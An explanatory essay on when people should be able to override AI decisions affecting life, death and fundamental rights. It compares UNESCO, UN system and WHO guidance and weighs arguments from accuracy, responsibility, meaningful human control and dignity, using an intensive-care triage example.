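# Human override of AI decisions about life, death and fundamental rights, and supervision across the AI life cycle

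## What does it mean for a person to override an AI decision?

To override an AI system is to reject, change, reverse or stop what it has decided or is doing. Choosing not to use the system at all also counts. This matters because hospitals, police forces and public agencies now use software to score, rank and sort people in matters where an error can deprive someone of life, liberty or income. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), under which life and death decisions should, as a rule, stay with people. In its guidance on AI for health, which the UN's telecommunication agency reissued as ITU (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) similarly asks that humans remain in full control of medical decisions.

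Override is one power within human oversight, which covers all the arrangements people use to watch, question and correct an AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines oversight as people actively supervising a system, assessing its outputs and, where necessary, intervening by "overriding, suspending, or disregarding" an output. Much oversight involves no intervention. For example, an auditor who reads a sample of last year's decisions oversees the system without changing any of them. UNESCO also includes oversight by the public, as well as by individuals.

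Case-level review is narrower because a person checks only one AI output about one individual, before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who agrees with the output has not overridden it. If she rejects an output that was correct, she has made a false override.

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and four patients who need it. An AI system reads their records, estimates how likely each is to survive with intensive care, and shows the doctor on duty a ranked list. In the ITU edition of their guidance, the WHO experts raise the concern that health services using AI to allocate scarce resources may do so unfairly, for example because the data are biased.

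### Advice and decisions

The list on the doctor's screen could be decision support or an automated decision. Decision support is an output that a person should weigh before deciding. For example, the doctor reads the ranking and the charts, looks at the patients and assigns the bed. An automated decision takes effect by itself, as it would if the software booked the bed for the first patient on the list and notified the ward. Fixed rules can automate a decision as completely as machine learning can, and EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both.

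What happens when the person does nothing also matters. With a person in the loop, the system waits, so the bed stays empty until the doctor approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts while she watches, and she has to step in to stop it. For example, the software might book the bed after ten minutes unless she objects. The Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a person on the loop. Its safety driver was supposed to take over when needed, but investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone, and the car did not need her approval to keep driving.

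Decision support always formally keeps a person in the loop, but the line between supporting a decision and making it is less firm in practice, because the software selects the relevant data and draws inferences from them before the person sees a recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and to discount evidence against it or not look for any, blurs the line further. For example, a doctor with this bias may give a bed to the first patient on the software's list without noticing that the software has treated an old diagnosis as current.

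In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a British police force, began to use the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias, since a good officer and a good tool would also agree often. To settle the question, we would need to know how officers behaved when the tool was wrong. Whether or not the officers were biased, EDPS draws sound practical advice from the case. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer (the hospital, agency or firm that uses the system) should presume that the system is operating on its own and arrange its oversight accordingly.

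### Which decisions are at stake

A life and death decision is one in which a wrong answer can kill. Doctors make such decisions when they choose or withhold a treatment, and when they triage patients by deciding who gets care first or who gets an intensive-care bed. Police officers and soldiers make them when they decide whether to use force. UNESCO also says that a human should make the final determination when a decision's impact is irreversible or hard to reverse, even if no life is at stake.

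A much larger group of decisions affects fundamental rights, which are basic rights protected by law, such as life, liberty, privacy, equal treatment, social security and a fair hearing. Detention takes away liberty. A refusal of asylum can return someone to the danger they fled, and a benefits office that stops a payment may leave a household unable to buy food or pay rent. When an insurer declines to cover care, the patient may go untreated. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, list medical diagnosis, legal decisions and asylum evaluations among the fields where they expect human oversight to become essential.

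Some decisions belong to both groups. Since 2010 the Basque Country's justice system has used a tool first developed for the police to score the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. If the score is too low, a victim may go without protection, and if it is too high, a suspect may lose his liberty for no good reason. A judge who overrides the score could make either mistake.

### The forms of override, from first to last

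Most opportunities to override an AI decision come before or after the last-second button press that people tend to picture.

The earliest form of override is refusing to use the system. The ITU edition of the WHO guidance lists deciding whether to use AI for a particular health-care decision first among the practices that keep clinicians in charge. The refusal can be as broad as the hospital's board declining to buy the ranking software, or as narrow as one doctor setting the ranking aside for tonight because one of the four patients has a disease so rare that the software can hardly have learned anything about it. UNESCO places the burden of justification on whoever wants to use AI, who should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it, does not violate human rights, and has a rigorous scientific foundation.

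A hospital that adopts the software still chooses how much to leave to it. The WHO experts mention varying the level of human discretion and building systems that, where appropriate, rank options instead of producing a single decision. If the software ranks four patients, the doctor can notice that the first two are nearly level, whereas if it gives her a single name, she can only accept or refuse it. The hospital could restrict the software further by consulting it only when two doctors disagree. These choices limit what an output can bring about before there is any output to reject.

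A person vetoes an AI decision after the system produces its output but before that output takes effect. For example, a doctor may know that the patient the software ranked first for a bed has refused ventilation, and give the bed to another patient. Faas and colleagues point out that a person can also intervene by changing the inputs, such as correcting a mistyped blood value and running the ranking again, or by handing the intervention to someone else, such as a senior consultant. The EDPS considers the period between output and effect potentially the most consequential for oversight, because a reviewer can still prevent the harm.

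Once the decision has taken effect, a person can only try to reverse it. UNESCO asks that people be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. This can work fairly well for a benefits claim, because the agency can restore the payment and pay the arrears, although the claimant has meanwhile lived without the money. It may not work at all for the intensive-care bed. The first patient is on a ventilator, and moving him could kill him. If the patient who should have had the bed has died, the decision can no longer be corrected. The WHO experts want machine autonomy to be "intrinsically reversible", which is best read as a demand about the software's powers, since a hospital can withdraw the power to book beds at any time but cannot undo every result of having granted it.

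The last form is stopping the system altogether. Suppose that over several weeks the doctors come to suspect that the software ranks dialysis patients near the bottom whatever their real prospects. Switching it off would protect all of these patients, including those whose doctors hadn't noticed the problem and so wouldn't have vetoed the ranking, but the ward would need another way to allocate beds that same evening. The EDPS checklist includes a "stop-the-line" authority that lets operators pause or halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. It also provides for recording and analysing every override, so that individual doctors' vetoes can together become evidence against the software. According to EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is deficient in design and should not go into production until its developers have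 dealt with the risks.

### The life cycle

People can supervise an AI system long before it produces anything to override. UNESCO defines the life cycle broadly. It starts with research and design, continues through deployment and everyday use, and ends when someone shuts the system down and takes it apart. Financing, trade, maintenance and evaluation all count as parts of it. In 2022 the UN system adopted principles for its own organisations that build on UNESCO's Recommendation. Faas and colleagues use a coarser division, in which people can exercise oversight at design time, at run time, or at inspection time, when they examine what a system has done.

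At design time, the provider, the firm that develops the intensive-care software and puts it on the market, decides what the score should predict. Survival until discharge and survival for five years are both defensible targets, but the second will tend to push older patients down the list. Procurement and tests on the hospital's own patients follow. At run time, the software ranks the patients, as on the night when four of them need one bed. At inspection, the hospital compares the rankings with what happened to the patients. Eventually the hospital retires the software, and someone has to decide when to do so and what replaces it.

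### Being allowed to override and being able to

Having the authority to override an AI decision does not ensure that a person can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to change the category. According to EDPS, this was difficult in practice because advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and because the outputs were hard to check against the person in front of them. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

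When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members had no authority to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so they could not have overridden it even with better training or more time.

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. Faas and colleagues summarise them as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The doctor has causal power if the booking software lets her give the bed to a patient other than the one at the top of the list. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about the patients and the software to recognise a bad ranking. She lacks self-control if she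 is too exhausted to be in charge of what she does. Her intentions are fitting if she is trying to get the right patient into the bed, rather than mainly trying to avoid having to explain herself. EDPS calls the third condition agency and adds that staff can exercise it only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for overriding.

The time available limits how well a person can check an AI system's decisions. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran with psychologists and computer scientists, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops about exam grades, and they produced descriptions of the work rather than a measured rate of missed errors. Still, the participants had only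 the grades to check, while a clinician overseeing an AI system may also have a ward to run.

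## What do the WHO and United Nations texts require?

UNESCO, the UN system and the WHO all want a person to make the final decision on matters of life and death. They differ on which other decisions must stay with people, how much a person has to do, and whether there can be exceptions. All three texts are guidance, so a hospital that ignored them would break the law only if a separate, binding rule applied.

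### Which decisions must people keep?

Three paragraphs of UNESCO's Recommendation reserve different sets of decisions for humans. Paragraph 26 covers decisions whose effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, and decisions that "may involve" life and death, so the possibility of a death is enough. Paragraph 36 covers only life and death decisions. In the chapter on health, paragraph 123(e) covers every diagnosis and choice of treatment, however minor, so it would apply to a program that tells a patient her rash is eczema.

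The Recommendation has no test for when a decision is difficult to reverse. Even if a benefits agency pays the arrears, a claimant who lost her flat in the meantime may never get it back. Paragraph 26 applies where decisions "are understood to have" such an impact, so its application depends heavily on who judges the impact. An agency that looks only at its own accounts will find few irreversible decisions, but would probably find many more if it kept in touch with claimants for a year.

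The UN System Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of the UN's organisations, set out ten *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. The seventh, on human autonomy and oversight, extends UNESCO's rule from life and death decisions to other decisions that affect fundamental rights. This is a large extension for bodies such as the UN refugee agency, which decides asylum claims in some countries, and the World Food Programme, which decides who receives food aid. The principle applies whether or not an agency could later reverse its decision.

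The principle sets no minimum for how much a decision must affect a right. Software that schedules asylum interviews affects asylum claims, since a late interview prolongs the wait, but few people would want an official to approve every date. In 2024 the UN system added a model policy that sorts uses of AI by risk, which lets an organisation treat scheduling differently from the asylum decision.

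AlgorithmWatch's *Role of AI in COVID response increasingly questioned* quotes the WHO guidance's principle that humans should remain "in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Because the principle includes health-care systems, it also applies to decisions beyond the care of individual patients, such as how a ministry distributes ventilators among hospitals.

### How much does a person have to do?

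UNESCO's paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination", which most naturally means that a person must be in the loop. If the software books the intensive-care bed after ten minutes because the doctor was with another patient and missed the message, no human has made the decision, even though she had the power to object.

But a doctor who approves the top name in two seconds has made a final determination just as much as one who reads all four charts. UNESCO was aware that recommendations can sway people, and in paragraph 51 it asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions. However, an agency could satisfy paragraph 26 without doing any such research.

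UNESCO's requirement on explanations gives the person more information for judging a decision. Under paragraph 40, a decision should come with a meaningful explanation if the AI application affects someone in a way that is lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise risky. The doctor might then learn that the software ranked a patient last because of an old diagnosis of heart failure, and she could check whether the diagnosis was right. With only the ranking, she could do little more than compare it with her own impression of the patients.

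The UN system's principle uses the phrase "human intervention", which is looser because people can intervene before, during or after a decision. Suppose a relief agency's software removes families from a food list each month, and any family can appeal to an official who has the power to restore it. A person intervenes in every appeal, but a family that doesn't appeal loses its food without anyone reviewing its case. Under UNESCO's paragraph 26, a person would have to decide each removal, assuming that a month without food aid counts as hard to reverse. The UN wording also allows an equally strict reading, on the grounds that an agency that lets software remove families has already ceded the decision.

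The same principle is more concrete about the powers people must have. They must be able to decide whether, when and how to use an AI system, and to override its decisions. These powers cover most of the forms of override. However, people who have these powers may be unable to use them, as was often the case for Poland's employment advisers.

The practical suggestions in ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the reissued WHO guidance, are milder than "full control" taken literally. Oversight can depend on the risk, provided that it is always meaningful and that people can take back the machine's powers. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose while the patient sleeps isn't under full control in the literal sense, since nobody controls each adjustment, but it meets this milder standard if the patient can switch it off and go back to injections.

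Doctors also have less control if they can't discuss the software they use. According to AlgorithmWatch, the epidemiologist Laure Wynants told Technology Review that some hospitals were signing nondisclosure agreements with vendors of medical AI. When she asked doctors which software they used, they sometimes said they weren't allowed to tell her. A doctor in this position can still reject an output, but she can't ask colleagues at another hospital whether the same product ranks their dialysis patients too low, so she will probably take longer to notice a recurring error.

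It is also unclear which human should make the final determination that UNESCO calls for. It could be the doctor, or a bed manager who has never seen the patients. The WHO's principle of autonomy, as summarised in BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, requires AI systems to respect patients' rights and dignity and not to undermine people's ability to make informed decisions. A patient who has refused ventilation should therefore not be ventilated, whether the software or the doctor recommended it. UNESCO also asks that the professional, patient, caregiver or service user join the team as a "domain expert" when developers build the algorithm.

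### What does "as a rule" leave open?

UNESCO's paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI for reasons of efficacy and to cede control to it in limited contexts, as long as humans make the decision to cede control and keep the ultimate responsibility. It also says that "as a rule" people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. The phrase "as a rule" implies that there are exceptions, but UNESCO lists none and does not say who could grant them.

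Speed is probably the best reason for an exception. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, and the patient could be dead before a cardiologist could approve the shock. Its software may be far simpler than the hospital's ranking system, but it makes a life and death decision without human approval at that moment. The human decision came earlier, when the cardiologist recommended the device and the patient agreed to it.

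If this earlier decision counts as a "final human determination", paragraphs 26 and 36 are consistent, and people may decide in advance what a machine will do in a narrowly defined emergency. If every shock needs its own human determination, paragraph 26 forbids something that paragraph 36 seems to allow. UNESCO says that the Recommendation "needs to be understood as a whole", which favours the first reading.

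But that reading could justify far too much. A hospital might argue that its board made the final determination when it approved the booking software, and that each booking since has merely carried out that decision. I think the two cases differ in what people could foresee. The cardiologist knows which patient will receive the shock, what it will do and why it might be needed, whereas the board knew nothing about the four patients who now need the bed.

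A hospital could also appeal to efficacy, which UNESCO gives as a reason for relying on AI. If the software ranked patients better than the doctors did, the hospital might claim that the software should book the beds as well. The closest thing to a test for such claims is in paragraph 11, which covers conflicts between UNESCO's values and principles. It calls for an assessment of the context that takes proportionality into account, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The hospital would struggle to show that letting the software book the bed was necessary if it had ten minutes to phone another doctor.

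The UN system's principle replaces UNESCO's "should not" with "must not", but it keeps "as a rule". The stronger verb gives organisations less room to treat the rule as optional in ordinary cases, but the exceptions remain undefined. UNESCO's paragraph 123(e) has no such qualification. Under it, states regulating AI in health care should ensure that humans "always" take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting them. This provision is more specific than paragraph 36, so a health ministry has good reason to follow it instead.

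UNESCO is less strict about courts. Its paragraph on the judiciary lets judges use AI in their deliberations if there are sufficient safeguards for fundamental rights, judicial independence and human oversight, but doesn't expressly reserve the verdict for a human. Paragraph 26 fills much of this gap because it calls for a final human decision when the effects are hard to reverse. A prison sentence is hard to reverse because a court that quashes a conviction can't give back the months already served.

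UNESCO says that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it makes no exception for systems with a person in the loop. It also asks public authorities to assess whether adopting AI is appropriate before they choose a method, and says the state should prohibit any use that would violate its human rights obligations.

### The intensive-care bed under each standard

The table compares two ways of using the software. In one, the doctor sees the ranking and assigns the bed herself. In the other, the software books the bed for the top-ranked patient unless she objects within ten minutes. The verdicts are interpretations, since none of the texts discusses this case.

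| Standard | Decisions covered | What people must keep | Doctor chooses from the ranking | Software books unless she objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, paragraph 26 | Irreversible or hard to reverse; possibly life and death | Final determination | Meets it | Fails if she has not decided |
| Recommendation, paragraph 36 | Life and death | Control, as a rule | Meets it | Fails without a justified exception |
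| Recommendation, paragraph 123(e) | Diagnosis and treatment | Final decision, always | Meets it | Fails if she has not decided |
| UN system's principle on autonomy and oversight | Life and death; fundamental rights | Power to choose whether, when and how to use AI, and to override it; human intervention, as a rule | Meets it if she may set the ranking aside | Unclear: she can override, but the software may act without her |
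| WHO guidance, section 5.1 | Medical decisions and health-care systems | Full control, with meaningful oversight | Meets it if her oversight is meaningful | Probably fails, since the software can act before she has looked |

The UN system's principle would apply only if a UN organisation were using the software, for example in a field hospital. The ten-minute arrangement would then be a borderline case. The doctor can override the software, and a supporter could say that her chance to object is the human intervention. The stronger argument against the arrangement is that if she missed the message, the software alone would make a life and death decision, which is what ceding a decision ordinarily means.

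Suppose instead that the doctor is operating, no colleague can be reached, and all four patients will die if nobody gets the bed soon. Paragraph 36 might allow the software to book the bed, because a patient it could save would otherwise die. Paragraph 123(e) would not allow this if choosing who gets intensive care is a treatment decision. Even if it's a decision about resources, it is also a decision to withhold treatment from the three patients who don't get the bed.

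The ranked list passes much more easily, perhaps too easily. It meets all three of UNESCO's standards even if the doctor has given the bed to the software's first choice on each of the last hundred nights. Only the WHO's requirement for meaningful oversight gives a clear reason to ask whether she is still exercising any judgement, and it doesn't include a way for the hospital to find out.

### Oversight by the public

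In paragraph 35, UNESCO asks states to ensure that people can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle to physical persons or existing legal entities. It concludes that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", apparently because the responsible party may be a ministry, a hospital or a provider, and one employee monitoring the system can't hold any of them to account.

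The provider of the intensive-care software chooses whether it predicts survival for five years or survival until discharge, and the doctor on duty can't change that choice. Her medical training also gives her no special authority to decide how much a patient's remaining years should count. Patients' organisations, regulators and elected representatives could contribute to the provider's choice before the hospital buys the software.

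UNESCO suggests ways to involve people outside the organisation using the AI. Ethical impact assessments, which examine a system's likely effects on rights and society, should include external review and be open to the public where appropriate. When states acquire AI for sensitive fields such as policing, welfare, health care or the courts, data protection authorities and other public bodies should monitor its social and economic impact. UNESCO also asks for protection for whistle-blowers, who may be the only people able to tell outsiders that a hospital's doctors have stopped checking the rankings.

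UNESCO's concern with responsibility also leads it to oppose giving AI systems legal personality. If software could be liable, a provider might try to shift the blame onto something that has no money and can't be punished. Paragraph 42 instead ties responsibility and liability to each actor's role in the life cycle. On this view, the doctor who approved a ranking shouldn't automatically take the blame for the provider's faulty training data. UNESCO leaves states to decide each actor's share, through new liability rules or clearer interpretations of existing ones.

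### Whom do the texts address, and do they bind anyone?

UNESCO's Recommendation addresses member states both as users of AI and as regulators. It also offers ethical guidance to companies, researchers and others involved in the AI life cycle. It asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws or taking other suitable steps. States should monitor their own progress, while UNESCO helps with methods for assessing a country's readiness and the ethical impact of particular systems.

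Under paragraph 141, the Recommendation can't be read as changing states' obligations under international law or as approving acts contrary to human rights. If a government unlawfully detains someone based on an algorithm's output, it can't defend itself by pointing out that UNESCO's rules on AI are voluntary. The prohibition on arbitrary detention comes from human rights treaties that bind the states that have joined them, whether or not they use AI.

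The UN System Chief Executives Board wrote its principles to guide how the UN's own organisations use AI at every stage of the life cycle, and they are to be read together with other policies and international law. "Must not" is therefore an instruction to bodies such as the refugee agency. The principles would not cover a national asylum office that made its decisions in the same way, even though a mistaken refusal would harm the applicant just as much.

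The WHO experts wrote for a more varied audience. The annex to their guidance has separate advice for AI developers, ministries of health, and health-care institutions and providers. The advice for institutions first covers whether the technology is necessary and appropriate, then whether the setting is suitable and whether a provider should use it. ITU describes its edition as an informative publication and says mandatory provisions are outside its scope. BioDiritto lists two later WHO documents on AI for health, one from 2023 on regulatory considerations and one from 2025 on large multi-modal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

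In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a non-binding resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It encourages human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions or, where appropriate, human alternatives to them. This is weaker than UNESCO's paragraph 26, because a state could follow the resolution by letting software decide and offering a review afterwards. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and states discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks.

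In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue plans to meet in Geneva in July 2026, and human oversight is among its topics. Governments and other participants can use it to compare their approaches, but it cannot make binding rules.

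## Why should a human decide if the machine may be more accurate?

Reserving decisions for people could lead to more deaths if software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of hospitals makes 10,000 triage decisions a year, and that doctors get 6% of them wrong while an AI system would get 4% wrong. Leaving the decisions to the doctors would then result in 600 errors a year instead of 400. Anyone who defends the rules in the WHO and UN texts has to explain what benefit to patients justifies the 200 extra errors, or why the comparison is misleading.

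### The case for accuracy

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the philosopher Alex John London argues that when people and machines attempt the same task, medicine should be prepared to use whichever is likely to be more accurate and reliable. He draws on psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued for decades that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at particular diagnostic and predictive tasks. Clinicians also routinely overestimate their ability at these tasks. London calls neglecting an accurate tool out of respect for the profession a potentially "lethal hubris", since wrong diagnoses and predictions can kill.

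The argument doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the software reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients mainly needed the drugs to work. A doctor's sense that one patient looks sicker than another can be as hard to explain as a ranking produced by software.

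London does insist on rigorous, independent testing and continuous monitoring, so a provider's own claim of a 4% error rate wouldn't be enough for him.

Some opponents of autonomous machines accept part of this reasoning. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Yet he conceded that a soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a civilian may shoot out of an instinct for survival, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. He added that if robots could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be an obligation to use them.

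The accuracy argument is weakest in assuming that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If the hospitals count a triage decision as wrong whenever the bed goes to a patient with a lower chance of surviving until discharge, the software may well make fewer errors than the doctors. But the doctors may have made some of their 600 "errors" because they gave weight to something else, such as how many years a patient stood to lose. Better prediction can't show that they were wrong to do so. Still, this is a reason for the hospitals to settle the standard openly and in advance rather than let each doctor apply her own.

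### Who bears the errors?

Software that is more accurate than doctors on average can also be less accurate than they are for a particular group of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are on dialysis, and the doctors are equally accurate with everyone but the software is less accurate with dialysis patients.

| Patients | Number | Errors if doctors decide | Errors if the software decides |
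|---|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 130 (13%) |
| All others | 9,000 | 540 (6%) | 270 (3%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 400 (4%) |

The software still makes 200 fewer errors overall, but dialysis patients suffer more than twice as many as before. They could fairly object that the hospitals had made other patients safer by putting dialysis patients at greater risk.

Real systems have failed in this uneven way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites studies in which AI that reads chest X-rays missed disease more often in underserved populations. It also describes classifiers trained on wrist X-rays from patients of mixed ages that failed on children, whose bones have growth plates. The classifiers wrongly flagged so many healthy wrists that their results were of little use.

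A supporter of accuracy can accept all of this, because the hospitals could leave dialysis patients to the doctors and everyone else to the software. That would produce 60 plus 270 errors, or 330, which is fewer than either the doctors or the software would make alone. The unequal errors therefore justify a rule about which patients the software may rank, but not a requirement that a doctor review all 10,000 rankings. The doctors' errors should also be broken down by patient group, since a 6% average could hide a group whom doctors treat badly and the software would treat better.

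### Errors that nobody can repair

UNESCO reserves decisions for people partly because some effects are irreversible. Someone harmed by a reversible mistake can appeal and get a remedy, but a dead patient can't. On this reasoning, someone must catch an irreversible mistake before it takes effect, and that should be a human.

Irreversibility makes each error more serious, so it strengthens the case for giving the decision to the human or machine that makes fewer errors, rather than always to a human. A patient who dies from a misread chart is harmed equally whether a tired doctor or the software misread it. If all 10,000 triage decisions were irreversible, leaving them to the doctors would mean 200 more errors that nobody could repair. A different program could provide a second check where one would help.

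Irreversibility matters more when nobody is sure of the error rate. If the true rate is 14% instead of 4%, hospitals may find out only after hundreds of patients have died. A flaw in widely used software can harm patients in every hospital that bought it in the same week, whereas a careless doctor harms only her own patients. These risks are a good reason to introduce the software slowly, test it alongside doctors' decisions and keep the power to switch it off. They justify having a doctor check every ranking only during the trial period, or for as long as the checks prevent more errors than they cause.

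### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) assumes that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control those actions. He argues that the maker and the operator of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed for the harm it causes. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he concluded that society faced a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't bridge.

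Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). A programmer can't foresee everything that an autonomous weapon will do, a commander can't control it once it is operating on its own, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. If it commits an atrocity, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Heyns cites Sparrow for the view that if a weapon makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, using it is unethical and should be unlawful.

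Matthias's premise about prediction seems too demanding. After good tests, a hospital director can predict that the software will rank about 400 patients wrongly, even though she can't predict which ones. If she adopts the software knowing this, she can answer for the result, much as she answers for a staffing plan she knows will delay some patients. The premise is more plausible for software that keeps learning after the hospital installs it, because last year's tests may be a poor guide to this year's rankings.

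There may be too many responsible people rather than too few. The provider can blame the hospital for using the software on the wrong patients, its director can blame the provider's tests, and both can blame the doctor on duty. For military weapons, Heyns proposes that states could assign responsibility before deployment, split it among the people involved, and review recordings of every lethal use. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling large companies like Google and Apple.

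Asking a doctor to approve every ranking is a poor way to establish who is responsible for an error. The hospital could name her in the incident report, but blaming her would be unfair if she had no realistic way of noticing the error.

People also want more than someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate Matthias's worry, that nobody may be fairly to blame, from three others. People who use AI may be unable to explain their conduct to those it affects, officials may be unable to account for their decisions to the public, and the people who build and run a system may not feel that preventing harm is their job. A family that asks why their father didn't get the bed has an interest in a truthful answer even if the decision was correct and nobody deserves blame.

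Accountability has value apart from accuracy, but it's hard to believe that this value justifies 200 errors a year in intensive care when the hospital could get most of it with fewer errors. The software could assign the beds, and a named director with access to its records would have to explain each disputed decision to the family. The value of accountability is a strong reason to make someone answer for the software, but a much weaker reason to have that person make every decision.

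### Control without deciding each case

A director can't be responsible in any useful sense for software that she neither understands nor influences. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The conditions are adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for what they do if they act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

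The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also respond properly if the facts change, so being right so far isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this very well, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Triage software could make a similar mistake if it ranked patients low because they came from a ward where many people used to die. It might score well on old records and still rank these patients low after the ward had started admitting healthier people.

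The reasons an AI system should follow needn't be those of the person using it. They could be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, so a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules rather than its passenger's own view of them. Likewise, software that applies a hospital's agreed criteria may follow the relevant reasons better than a doctor who favours a friend.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with a drunk driver. He may be in no state to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would drive.

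Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the provider's engineers know that they had few records of dialysis patients, but assume that doctors will catch any bad rankings. The doctors accept that they are responsible for their patients, but assume that the engineers tested the software on everyone. Each group has only half of the required understanding, so the hospital has a responsibility gap even though everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

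On this account, a person can be responsible for a policy without deciding each case. The law professor Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general who understood all this could have meaningful control over attacks that nobody approved individually. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently meet this standard. Other critics of these weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

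The hospitals could therefore have meaningful control over 10,000 automated bookings. A doctor's approval of all 10,000 wouldn't guarantee that control, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little.

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack meets both of its conditions, which makes her guilt clear but doesn't help her victims.

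### Dignity and being killed by a machine

Heyns's argument from dignity would hold even if autonomous weapons were safer than soldiers. He writes that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. A machine can't do this because, in his words, "Machines lack morality and mortality". He asks whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify it.

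Campaigners make much the same case. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* argues that fully autonomous weapons threaten the rights to life and to a remedy and undermine human dignity. *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), bases the dignity argument on the fact that an inanimate machine would have the power to decide when to end a life, though it can't understand or respect the value of life.

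One objection is that killing by humans is often no more respectful. A soldier who shells a distant position may never think about the people there. Heyns replies that delegating the decision to a machine rules out deliberation even where it was feasible. He adds that soldiers can show compassion beyond what the law demands, whereas a robot that only meets the legal minimum can't.

A civilian who would rather face the robots because they are less likely to kill her is harder to answer. If dignity is supposed to protect her, it seems odd to protect it by exposing her to a greater risk of death. A defender of Heyns could say that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and that her preference doesn't make it acceptable for a state to kill other people by machine. Whether that is convincing depends on whether consequences are all that matter, which is a much older dispute that facts about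 weapons won't settle.

Where the dignity argument succeeds, it requires a person to deliberate about each use of lethal force, as many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also want. Quickly signing a list of targets wouldn't satisfy it. The argument applies much less clearly to triage. Heyns distinguishes lethal robots from surgical and rescue robots, which affect life and death without deciding to kill anyone. Triage ranks patients to save as many people as possible, and it doesn't target the patients who don't get a bed.

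Heyns later extended the argument to policing. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports his view that life, personal security and dignity outweigh the advantages of handing police work to machines. He also pointed out that a state has a very different relationship with the people it protects than with its enemies in war.

### Reasons and a hearing

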